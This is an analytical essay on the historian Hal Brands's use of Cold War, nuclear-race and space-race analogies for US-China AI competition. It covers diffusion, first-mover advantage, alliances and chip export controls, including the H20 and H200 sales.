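# Hal Brands's Cold War analogies for the US-China AI competition

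## What Brands takes from the Cold War

Hal Brands is an American historian who argues that the United States can learn how to compete with China by studying how it competed with the Soviet Union. Since 2025 he has extended that argument to artificial intelligence, where both countries are trying to build the most capable systems and turn them into economic and military strength. Some developers expect the effort to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Brands does not claim to know whether they are right. He thinks the countries that master the main technologies of an era tend to set its rules, and he wants the United States to keep that position.

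Brands is a professor at Johns Hopkins University's graduate school of international affairs in Washington. He is also a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in the same city, and a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. He previously advised the secretary of defense. Five of his works matter most here. In 2021 Brands and John Lewis Gaddis, a Cold War historian at Yale, published the essay *The New Cold War* in Foreign Affairs magazine. Brands published the book *The Twilight Struggle* in 2022. He turned to AI in an August 2025 column and discussed it again late that year in an interview with James Pethokoukis for an AEI podcast. In 2026 he edited *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of eighteen chapters, and wrote its introduction and last chapter.

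### A cold war, but not the Cold War

Brands and Gaddis answered "yes and no" when asking whether the world was entering a new cold war. In lower case, a cold war is any protracted rivalry between great powers, and they thought it beyond debate that the United States and China had entered one. Such rivalries are as old as history, and some became shooting wars. The capitalized Cold War was a single episode that ran from the mid-1940s to about 1991, with its own adversaries and issues, such as the balance of power after World War II. Brands and Gaddis judged that none of those issues mattered as much in 2021.

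The distinction lets them borrow from the Soviet case without having to show that China resembles the Soviet Union. They set out both what can be known about the new rivalry and what cannot. China will remain chiefly a land power with anxious neighbors, so expansion is likely to overstretch it, but nobody can say what its rail, road and port projects will mean for Eurasia. They also think that democracies recover from shocks faster than autocracies do. An autocrat who claims to be infallible has no one else to blame, while the American separation of powers gives the country something to return to after a crisis. They therefore expect autocracies to do better in a short contest and democracies in a long one.

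In *The Twilight Struggle*, Brands largely sets the labels aside. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research center that hosted him for a talk on the book, he believes Americans should look to the Cold War for lessons whether or not the comparison is accurate. He gave two reasons in a January 2022 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *A New Era of Great Power Competition, With Hal Brands*. First, policymakers will use history anyway, because they carry memories and favorite examples into office, so historians should help them use it openly and rigorously. Second, the Cold War is the only time the United States has competed with an authoritarian rival for decades. Axios' *What the U.S. should learn from Cold War history* quotes the book as calling the Cold War "the only history of sustained competition that America has."

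Brands concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Lake Preston-Self lists the differences in *Review – The Twilight Struggle* (E-International Relations, 2025): neither Russia nor China has the global military reach that the Soviet Union once had, the Western alliances are long established, and the American and Chinese economies depend on each other far more than the American and Soviet economies did. Brands therefore promises sharper judgment rather than a "blueprint for victory."

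Brands borrowed the phrase "twilight struggle" from John F. Kennedy, who used it in 1961 for a contest that was neither peace nor open war. His more technical term is long-term competition, a rivalry that a country pursues over decades by building lasting advantages at a cost it can sustain. His main rules follow from the length of the contest. Resources are finite, so a country has to tolerate weakness in some places to be strong in others. It should press the rival's weak points and make the rival spend more than it spends itself. Above all, it should avoid policies that drain its own strength.

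### The strategy in *The Twilight Struggle*

Ten chapters discuss the history, each focusing on one problem. Brands begins with how American officials developed a strategy and created "situations of strength" among their allies. He then turns to competition under the threat of nuclear war, the contest for the periphery (the poorer regions that neither bloc firmly held), efforts to put pressure on the Soviet bloc itself, and the use of diplomacy to set limits. The later chapters cover understanding the enemy, organizing the government, winning the contest between two political systems, and managing the end of the rivalry.

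Brands treats containment as a model strategy. George Kennan, an American diplomat, argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders were hostile and insecure but, unlike Hitler, in no hurry. The United States could therefore block Soviet expansion wherever it appeared and wait for the Soviet system to change, without starting a preventive war or withdrawing from Europe. Brands considers it a strength that Kennan's article contained hardly any policy instructions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this ambiguity allowed containment to survive forty years of world events and brutal political fights at home. He similarly advises the United States to agree on a theory of what today's contest can achieve and let successive governments revise the means.

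Hostile reviewers blamed the same vagueness for some of the worst American decisions. The New Republic's reviewer pointed out that Kennan said he had meant containment mainly for Europe and Japan, but the Truman administration used it to justify backing French colonial forces in Vietnam. *The Last Cold War Was Disastrous* (2022), a review in Jacobin, complained that containment had come to mean anything to anyone. Brands has good evidence that a loose doctrine can last, but Vietnam suggests that it does not keep a country out of bad wars.

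Brands treats Vietnam as a disaster. James Lebovic, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarizes the argument, with page references, in *H-Diplo REVIEW ESSAY 447* (2022). In Brands's account, American officials mistook nationalist aims for Communist ones, spent lives and money on a futile war, and then lost the will to compete elsewhere: "overreach in the 1960s produced underreach in the 1970s." The United States recovered in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration promoted market reform and backed democratic openings that already had momentum. The lesson is to separate what is central from what is peripheral before commitments multiply. According to Axios, Brands also thinks the problem is smaller now because these regions have less potential for conflict than they did during the decades of decolonization.

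Brands's chapter on taking the fight to the enemy includes an odd case, President Eisenhower's heavy pressure on China in the 1950s. Brands thinks Eisenhower, who did not expect to win China over, wanted to make it so dependent on Moscow that it would ask for more than Moscow could give. The two Communist powers did eventually fall out. Brands sees a similar weakness in the partnership between China and Russia today. He told Axios that it works best when the two countries are roughly equal, but China is pulling ahead.

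Brands argues that a country can compete and cooperate with a rival at the same time. In the late 1960s, Washington and Moscow created the nuclear non-proliferation regime while they fought for influence in the Third World. They also worked together to eradicate smallpox. Some agreements, such as the neutralization of Austria in the mid-1950s, reduced the risk of war only at the margins, but he thinks they were still worthwhile. In 2022 he applied the lesson to climate change, arguing that the United States should seek Chinese cooperation on that issue alone and should not offer geopolitical concessions in return. He expected Beijing to resist and called the outcome a test of stamina. In his column *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he applies it to AI, writing that if the United States considers pausing or pacing its most advanced AI work, it must make a serious effort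 to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint.

Brands gives Ronald Reagan much of the credit for how the Cold War ended. He argues that Reagan's military buildup pushed an already weak Soviet Union into an arms competition it could not afford, and that Reagan and George H. W. Bush then cultivated Mikhail Gorbachev and gave him a dignified way to retreat. Brands concludes that the United States should make China and Russia expect heavy losses from aggression, but should avoid leaving a desperate, nuclear-armed government no way to back down. Lebovic finds the account thoughtful but asks what evidence shows that the buildup persuaded Soviet leaders to give up. He suggests that the United States may just have been lucky with Gorbachev, and that the same policies might have led to a longer Cold War under a different Soviet leader.

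### The failures he admits

Brands includes American failures in his account of the Cold War. He writes that American officials wrongly believed the Soviets shared their view of nuclear weapons, and that they failed for decades to free Eastern Europe from Soviet control. He calls McCarthyism, the hunt for Communists in American public life, "far more destructive than the threat it was meant to counter." In Nicaragua, he reports, American-backed war killed a larger share of the population in the 1980s than the United States lost in the Civil War, both world wars, Korea and Vietnam combined.

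Reviewers object to how Brands judges the harms and failures of American policy. The New Republic's reviewer notes that he dwells on the harm the Vietnam War did to the United States and neglects the Vietnamese dead, as many as three million people. Lebovic finds that the book repeatedly treats failures as useful. In its account, détente, the relaxation of tensions in the 1970s, did not deliver cooperation, but its failure reminded Americans to compete. American policy may have provoked harsher repression in Eastern Europe, but that "could, paradoxically, be a form of success." This is a serious problem for a book of lessons, because if failures count toward the victory as well as successes, a strategist cannot tell from the history which policies to repeat.

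Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute gives Brands a friendlier reading in the Washington Free Beacon's *Lessons from the Last Cold War*. The reassuring lesson he draws is that a country can make many mistakes in a long contest and still win if it learns from them. The United States won despite Vietnam and the economic troubles of the 1970s. But Watson finds it hard to imagine an American victory if Truman had not secured the industrial centers of Western Europe and Japan at the start.

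### AI came later

*The Twilight Struggle* contains little about AI. None of its chapter titles mentions AI or any other technology, and the reviewers argue about Korea, Vietnam and Reagan without mentioning AI. When Brands discussed technology in 2022, his example was the Chinese company Huawei and its 5G telephone networks. His essay with Gaddis mentions AI only in passing, remarking that artificial intelligences will surely be as fallible as people. Brands began applying Cold War analogies to AI in his work from 2025 on.

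In the AEI interview, Brands said AI fits a historical pattern in which the country that leads in the key technologies sets the rules of its time, as Britain did in the nineteenth century and the United States did in the twentieth. He thought the United States was doing well in the race to build the most advanced models but was less sure about the race for diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy or a military. He also urged the government to think as hard about AI as a tool of national power as it once did about the nuclear revolution.

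Brands was more skeptical of warnings of catastrophe. He said that many predictions that AGI will bring runaway escalation rest on a misunderstanding of international politics, and often of the Cold War. Those subjects are within his expertise, but the fear that people will lose control of the systems themselves is outside it, and he told Pethokoukis that he was not competent to assess some of the technical claims about AGI. He wants policymakers to take such scenarios seriously without letting them halt the competition.

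The idea of long-term competition is also harder to apply to AI. Kennan's strategy depended on having time, as does Watson's reassurance that a country can correct its mistakes. If the first country to reach AGI gained a lasting advantage, an early mistake could be impossible to correct, and the contest would be more like the sprint that Brands and Gaddis thought autocracies often win. Brands's emphasis on diffusion implies a longer race, which keeps more of the Cold War history relevant. His 2026 volume, however, closes with a chapter that bases stability in the AGI era on American advantage.

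### Objections to the analogy

Critics of the Cold War comparison usually begin with China's size. *To Win the "New Cold War" Forget the "First Cold War"*, an essay for the Alexander Hamilton Society, a US foreign-policy group, cites Brands and Gaddis among others but criticizes the analogy in general. The Soviet economy barely reached half the size of the American one. China's was about three quarters as large in 2021, and a single Chinese shipyard launched more tonnage a year than all American yards together. During the Cold War, the United States could offset Soviet numbers with better weapons. The essay doubts that it can do so against a rival this strong, and warns against simply doing more of what worked before.

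Brands accepts the diagnosis. He told AEI that the only way to handle China is "to operate with scale," which means pooling the industry and supply chains of the United States and its allies. Adding the allies' economies does answer the problem of size, but the plan is weaker if the allies won't choose sides. The Alexander Hamilton Society essay gives reason to expect hedging, since much of East Asia looks to Washington for security and to Beijing for trade. The essay also cites an Australian study that put China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies, including AI. That is weaker evidence for AI because the lead is in high-impact research, and Brands said in late 2025 that American firms still made most of the leading AI models.

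Trade is the harder difference, because the United States and China exchanged more than $615 billion in goods in 2020, and nothing comparable tied Washington to Moscow. Brands proposes selective decoupling, in which the United States would keep Huawei out of its networks but go on buying Chinese textiles and washing machines. He suggested in 2022 that this ordinary trade might cushion the relationship and give Washington leverage in a crisis. The Alexander Hamilton Society essay draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland to argue that partial separation can be dangerous, because states that depend on each other become more likely to fight when they expect to lose the trade, as Japan did after the American oil embargo before World War II. China has also shown that it has leverage over the United States. By Brands's own account in 2025, Chinese controls on rare earth exports forced President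 Trump to attend to supply chains.

The same essay raises the problem of hindsight. People who reason from the Cold War know that the superpowers never went to war with each other and that one of them collapsed, so they are liable to expect a similar ending. Lebovic argues that Brands, knowing how the Cold War ended, plays down evidence that American strategy was less coherent and less successful than he suggests. If the Soviet system carried the seeds of its own destruction, as Brands believes, much of the effort and bloodshed may have been unnecessary. The New Republic's reviewer cites the historians Campbell Craig and Fredrik Logevall, who hold that the United States had largely achieved containment by 1949.

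Brands replies that the United States achieved nearly all its aims without a third world war, which few people in the late 1940s would have thought possible. That is true and a good reason to study the case, but one successful contest cannot show which policies produced the result. Preston-Self also notes that critics may fault Brands for drawing general lessons without consulting Soviet or Chinese archives. Brands's wider comparisons, from Napoleon to the world wars, help somewhat, but none is another example of the United States outlasting a rival in peacetime.

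The last worry is that the framing intensifies the rivalry it describes. The New Republic's reviewer argued that Brands's view of the United States as the leader of the free world fighting global tyranny makes compromise a form of surrender. The reviewer also asked why autocratic governments in Beijing and Moscow must be hostile, given that Communist China was a partner against the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Others make the general argument without directing it at Brands. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes, discussing their book *The Rivalry Peril* with Lawfare, said that a destructive rivalry is a choice. The China specialist Michael Swaine, in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), argues that competition has become an end in itself. He describes a crisis simulation in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute to reassure the Chinese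 team, which thought the ship was now in a safer position from which to attack. One exercise is weak evidence, and officials could misread each other this way under any doctrine.

Swaine asks what kind of stable relationship the competition is supposed to produce. Brands had described two possible outcomes in 2022. In the optimistic one, firm competition persuades China to become less assertive, and the two countries settle into something like détente. In the other, which he found more likely, the rivalry stays intense until Chinese power declines or the regime evolves, and the United States contains Chinese influence in the meantime. He added that this does not require a policy of regime change. Still, it gives Xi Jinping's government little reason to expect that restraint would end the pressure. The limited bargains Brands favors would have to work without that expectation, as he thinks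 they did with Moscow.

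## The nuclear and space races as guides to the AI race

Brands wants the United States to keep competing hard with China partly because he thinks the country that sets the pace in an era's key technologies "tends to set ..." In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) made this argument and called great-power competitions "fundamentally technological contests." The column appeared on August 12, 2025, a few weeks after Washington and Beijing each published an AI plan.

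### From technology to power

The rules Brands has in mind include who may sail where and on what terms countries trade. Because he counts AI among the key technologies of this century, he concludes that the United States has to lead in it. By this he means that American firms should invent the best systems and that the American economy and military should make the best use of them.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about rules, and the evidence for it is thin. Brands's two examples, nineteenth-century Britain and the twentieth-century United States, were also rich, and for much of those periods they led the world in manufacturing and had the strongest navy, so the two cases cannot show how much of their influence came from technology. Brands partly allows for this, telling Pethokoukis that a leading country must dominate both technologies and "the processes that are needed to turn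 those into broad-based economic gains."

He is cautious about how much AI will matter. In the same interview he grouped it with quantum technology, synthetic biology and advanced robotics, and said that in many cases the value was still unproven. He thinks AI could add to national power by raising productivity across the economy and by helping the military, for instance by giving commanders a clearer picture of a war in the western Pacific or coordinating swarms of small weapons in the Taiwan Strait. Neither requires AGI, so there would still be a case for competing if AGI were never developed.

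### The bomb and the satellite

Brands says little about the nuclear race when he discusses AI. He told Pethokoukis that people sometimes imagine a technological finish line, and that the first country to develop nuclear weapons did gain "a significant military advantage." He has said even less about space. Neither the column nor the interview mentions the Sputnik satellite or the Moon landing, and none of the ten chapters of *The Twilight Struggle* is about the space race. The closest is the chapter on the contest between two political systems. Other writers and politicians have made most of the comparisons between the space race and AI.

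The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It reassured Western Europe when Soviet armies outnumbered Western ones, but it did not let the United States dictate terms. During those four years Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Soviet Union caught up sooner than most American officials expected, partly because spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, had passed on its designs. If a lead in AI resembles the atomic monopoly, it will be valuable but short, and rivals will shorten it by copying.

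The Soviet Union led the space race at first but eventually lost it. It launched Sputnik 1 on October 4, 1957, and Americans panicked over an apparent gap in space technology, as RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* recounts. According to *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the US government then tripled the National Science Foundation's funding in a year, created loans for students of engineering and foreign languages through a new education act, and set up NASA and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 1958. Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, which Arena Magazine's *Welcome to the Everything Race* describes as a convincing victory.

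The Soviet lead in satellites was small. The United States put its own satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit less than four months after Sputnik. The Soviets went on to other firsts, including the first person in space, but landing on the Moon became the deciding goal because President Kennedy chose it in 1961, when the United States was behind, and it was far enough off to leave time to catch up.

A strategist who reasons from the nuclear race would try to reach AGI first and make good use of the lead. One who reasons from the space race would worry less about early leads and more about paying for a long effort, which is closer to Brands's idea of long-term competition. But the space race is a poor guide to AI funding, because companies now supply most of the money. Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for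 the US and China* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. The money that followed Sputnik supported long-term research with no immediate commercial payoff, but Chan warned that American universities lack the computing power for such work.

The release of a strong model by DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, in January 2025 was a test of the comparison. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment." RUSI, a British defense think tank, thought the release had caused alarm but was not a turning point.

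### How far ahead the United States is

In the full column, which Asia Business Daily also published in translation as *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, Brands reported that American officials estimated the US lead at up to two years. Two years is about half the length of the US atomic monopoly. Brands considered American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic world-class but thought DeepSeek and other Chinese firms were catching up fast.

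Estimates from 2026 are much shorter. In April, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by "several months or more." The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an essay on a national security site, puts the gap at two to three months.

| Achievement | First to reach it | Time before the rival matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | About four years |
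| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | Under four months |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | Never matched |
| Leading AI models, officials' estimate of August 2025 | United States | Up to two years |
| Leading AI models, Chan, April 2026 | United States | Several months or more |
| Leading AI models, The Cipher Brief, 2026 | United States | Two to three months |

The drop in the estimated American lead from two years to a few months probably overstates how much ground China has gained. "Up to two years" was an upper limit, and it came from officials with a policy to defend. The shortest figure comes from an opinion essay that describes no method. Still, both estimates from 2026 are in months, which makes the American position look more like the Soviet lead in satellites than like the atomic monopoly. Chinese companies also already offer models that customers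 around the world choose to use, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949. But a lead of a month matters more when a technology is changing quickly, so counting months alone understates the remaining American advantage.

### More than one race

Brands does not think the size of this gap is decisive, because diffusion is a separate race from the one toward AGI, and he is less confident of America's position in diffusion.

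Brands writes in his column that China is putting robots and heavy automation into factories that are already among the best in the world, and that it uses AI to tighten political control at home. It also spreads its technology and standards to developing countries through programs such as the Digital Silk Road. Chinese companies excel at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Brands thought China could win users and market share this way without having the most advanced systems.

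He added that authoritarian rule helps China, because Beijing can direct private innovation more easily than Washington can. This is hard to reconcile with the view he and Gaddis took in 2021, that autocracies do better in short contests and democracies in long ones. Putting AI to use is the long contest, and he thinks China has the advantage in it.

Later evidence mostly supports Brands's worry. Chan testified that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures are only rough signs of diffusion, because a download does not show that anyone's work became more productive, and many industrial robots use little AI. Chan also credited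 American startups and businesses with driving adoption at home, and noted that American AI companies earn far more directly from their models. The evidence therefore does not show that the United States is losing this race.

Even a country that leads in both may struggle to turn its lead into influence. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points to slow adoption, social upheaval and continued dependence on other countries' resources as formidable obstacles. These obstacles are a problem for Brands's claim about who sets the rules, which assumes that the leader can turn technology into power.

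### How long being first helps

First-mover advantage is the lasting benefit, if any, of reaching a technology before rivals do. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, wrote the chapter on it in *Geopolitics of AI*. Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the volume, says this is one of the chapters that give it more evidence than policy collections usually have. Horowitz had already argued in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that a first mover keeps its advantage longest when an innovation is expensive and forces a military to reorganize. Other navies could see how useful aircraft carriers were, for example, but few could afford them or learn to build a fleet around them.

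The comparison with AI holds only partly. Training a leading model is expensive enough to keep most countries out, but open-weight models give everyone else nearly the same capability for very little money. Reorganizing a military to use AI is harder to copy, and the United States may be held back by its own procedures. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. If the American lead is three months, rivals will have matched the model well before American forces can use it.

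Mark Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, writes more bluntly in his chapter of the volume that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage." If he is right, leading AI models will become ordinary goods that any country can buy. Brands partly concedes this in his concluding chapter, where he writes that first movers are "eventually overtaken." Alnajar objects that Brands applies this point to the leads of America's rivals but not to the American lead he wants to preserve.

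Others expect an early lead in AI to grow. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) describes a split between people who think rivals will imitate breakthroughs quickly and people who think catching up will become slower and costlier. Several of Jake Sullivan's colleagues in the Biden administration, where he was national security adviser, leaned toward the second view. Key members of the administration came to worry that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give the first country to build it lasting dominance, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People usually expect this because advanced AI could speed up AI research itself. Neither the atomic bomb nor Sputnik could help design its successor, so the nuclear and space races would be of little use as guides if this happened.

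oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign policy institute, likewise treats the contest between the two great powers as "first-past-the-post." The institute also finds that open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months, at least for now. So far, then, the record favors quick imitation. It cannot rule out a sudden change later, and Brands, who says he cannot judge the technical claims about AGI, has no independent way to settle the question.

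### Objections to the race itself

Many critics reject the idea of an AI race altogether. They are criticizing a common way of talking in Washington and Silicon Valley rather than Brands in particular, and he has already accepted some of their points. CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, published *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) three weeks before his column. The paper argues that the popular analogies to the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing share a flaw, because both projects had a clear endpoint, which AI lacks. It recommends treating the competition as a marathon and concentrating on adoption. Brands likewise denies in his column that the winner will simply be whoever crosses an imaginary line first.

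An essay in The Cipher Brief makes a similar objection to the White House's 2025 AI plan, which it likens to the races for the bomb and for space. A country either has an atomic bomb or does not, but AI improves by degrees, and no single threshold confers a decisive advantage. Brands accepts much of this but still wants the United States to stay ahead at the frontier. The essay also draws on the Cold War for its own remedy, recommending that the United States copy its arms control agreements with the Soviets.

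A harder objection for Brands is that talk of a race can create one. This is the main theme of *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind it, thinks that national competition over AI is inevitable, but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real need can.

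The nuclear and space races show that a country can race for years against an opponent it has misjudged. American scientists pushed for the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but near the end of the war American investigators found that Germany had not come close. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. These cases do not prove that the fear of China is mistaken.

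Transformer argues that this is happening now, and that AI companies benefit from it. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

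The article's evidence about China is stronger than its point that American companies' warnings are self-interested, since a self-interested claim can still be true. Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through its industries does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. The government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state AGI program would probably need. Chan also told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, though he acknowledged that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about pursuing it. Published plans would not reveal a secret program, but this evidence is still better than American companies' warnings.

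Brands recognizes some of the lobbying, and told Pethokoukis that people make spurious, self-interested arguments for selling advanced chips to China. But he does not accept the larger point that the United States could calm the contest by describing it differently, because he thinks other countries will pursue AI even if Americans do not. China's record supports him on adoption, which Beijing has pursued for its own economic reasons since at least 2017. There is much less evidence that China would race toward AGI if the United States did not.

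## Allies and technology denial

Brands wants the United States to pool its strength with its allies and keep the most important technology from its rival, as it did in the Cold War. In AI, denying China technology mainly means export controls, which legally limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States needs its allies' cooperation on these controls because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines.

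### The Cold War precedent

The United States founded NATO with Canada and ten European countries in 1949 and signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951. American aid helped rebuild the allies' industries, so the Soviet Union had to compete with most of the industrial world.

Most of these countries also joined CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members drew up shared lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and agreed not to sell them to the Soviet bloc without one another's consent. No treaty bound them, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. The restrictions covered computers, semiconductors and machine tools, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, which calls the system imperfect. In the best-known breach, in the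 early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machinery that could cut quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994.

Brands argues for chip controls in two places, his August 2025 column and the AEI interview, and mentions CoCom in neither. The comparison with CoCom is still a fair test of his argument. CoCom's members disagreed about how many goods to restrict, but they agreed on who the adversary was and gave up little trade by refusing to sell to it.

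### Why Brands wants a coalition

Brands thinks only a coalition has the scale to match China, and he told Pethokoukis that this applies to defense production too. He used drones as an example. American companies make large, expensive drones that the military buys a few dozen at a time, but a war might require 20,000 cheap ones a month. He thought the United States might be able to make enough for a war three or four years away, but only by working with friendly countries. He named Ukraine as one it could learn from.

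The allies' role in AI is narrower but harder to replace. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden administration's export controls, lists ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan among the makers of essential chipmaking equipment. If either government let its companies sell freely, American controls on this equipment would be much less effective. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* identifies inconsistent enforcement among allies as one problem already weakening the controls.

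Brands offered an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of how President Trump treats US allies. In the optimistic reading, Trump is realigning the alliances by pushing members to contribute more. European governments have raised defense spending, Japan and South Korea have promised large investments in American industry, and Australia, Japan and others have signed agreements on critical minerals. In the pessimistic reading, Trump is corroding the alliances by bargaining too hard. Brands visited South Korea a week after US immigration officers raided a site in Georgia, and South Koreans saw the raid as a national humiliation. Their government was also defending an unpopular promise to invest $350 billion in the American economy on terms that gave the Americans an unusually large share of the profits.

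Brands did not choose between the readings, and the allies' cooperation so far cannot show which is correct. He estimated that Europe would need 10 to 15 years to build forces that could fight effectively without the United States. European governments therefore have reason to stay close to Washington even if they no longer trust it. Brands pointed out that Trump's approach works only while allies still believe they can count on American protection.

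The evidence on AI leans toward the view that US alliances are corroding. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, which criticizes the administration and not Brands, finds that despite promising to coordinate export controls with allies, the White House in practice presses them to adopt American AI systems and does little to cooperate with them on innovation or enforcement. Chip controls need that kind of cooperation, as CoCom did.

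Allies may still have few alternatives. In the opening chapter of *Geopolitics of AI*, which RAND summarizes, Salman Ahmed and Matan Chorev argue that AI will frustrate countries that seek strategic autonomy, meaning more freedom of action and less dependence on others. They map the layers of capability a country needs to turn AI into national power, and think the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, which gives allies a reason to stay in an American coalition. But they also think that the leading powers will remain dependent on others, and that every country should manage its dependence rather than try to escape it. The United States manages its own dependence badly if it treats its allies as customers.

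### Chip controls and the H20

The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to CSIS, the controls worked in layers, first blocking sales of the advanced chips used to train leading AI models, then the software and machinery for making such chips, and then the components for building that machinery. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, as part of a small team that moved early on the controls.

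Brands's main evidence that export controls work is that Chinese companies admit it. He names none in the column, but the founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Such statements are good evidence because Chinese executives gain little by telling the US government that its policy hurts them, but they cannot show how much the controls delay Chinese AI development.

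Brands thinks the United States has since weakened its position, and the H20 chip shows why. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to be sold in China within American export limits. It cut the chip's computing speed but kept its fast memory, which made the H20 useful for running trained models. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

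Brands objected that this deal could encourage more business with China, since Washington would now profit from the exports it is supposed to police. In Asia Business Daily's version of the column, he also complained that Trump had shelved plans to update the controls while he sought a trade agreement with Beijing. He cited Buchanan's warning that the administration was giving China access to chips it needs for cyberwarfare and drone attacks. Buchanan is an expert but hardly neutral, since he helped create the export control policy. He later wrote the chapter on export controls in *Geopolitics of AI*, one of the chapters Alnajar praises for their evidence.

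In late 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. According to House committee figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of what companies had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

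In July 2026, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived in China despite export approvals, as reported by Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing was also limiting imports. It did not clear the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August, and then only case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

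Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but told investors on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The announcement came a day after Washington issued new export restrictions and a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, the sales that Brands objected to were still halted.

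In the spring of 2025, Trump made agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to build large data centers there. Brands accepted that the agreements could succeed, but he feared that the data centers might give China indirect access to the newest chips or become targets for Iranian missiles and drones. The concern about access is reasonable, because a company can use chips located in another country. James reports that ByteDance and Tencent must keep most of their licensed H200s outside mainland China. CNAS (2026) recommends technology that verifies where chips are, which would help against smuggling but would not reveal who is renting them remotely.

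### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. A more strategic version of the argument is that Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips will build on American technology and have less reason to develop their own. Jamison, a colleague of Brands at AEI, makes a similar argument about AI in general in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), writing that a country with a technological lead can spread its technology so widely that others get "hooked."

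Critics also argue that controls help fund China's substitutes. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* set out the reasoning in October 2022. Chinese chip designers could not match Nvidia's performance, so they had too few customers to earn what they needed to catch up. A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends buyers and their money to the Chinese designers.

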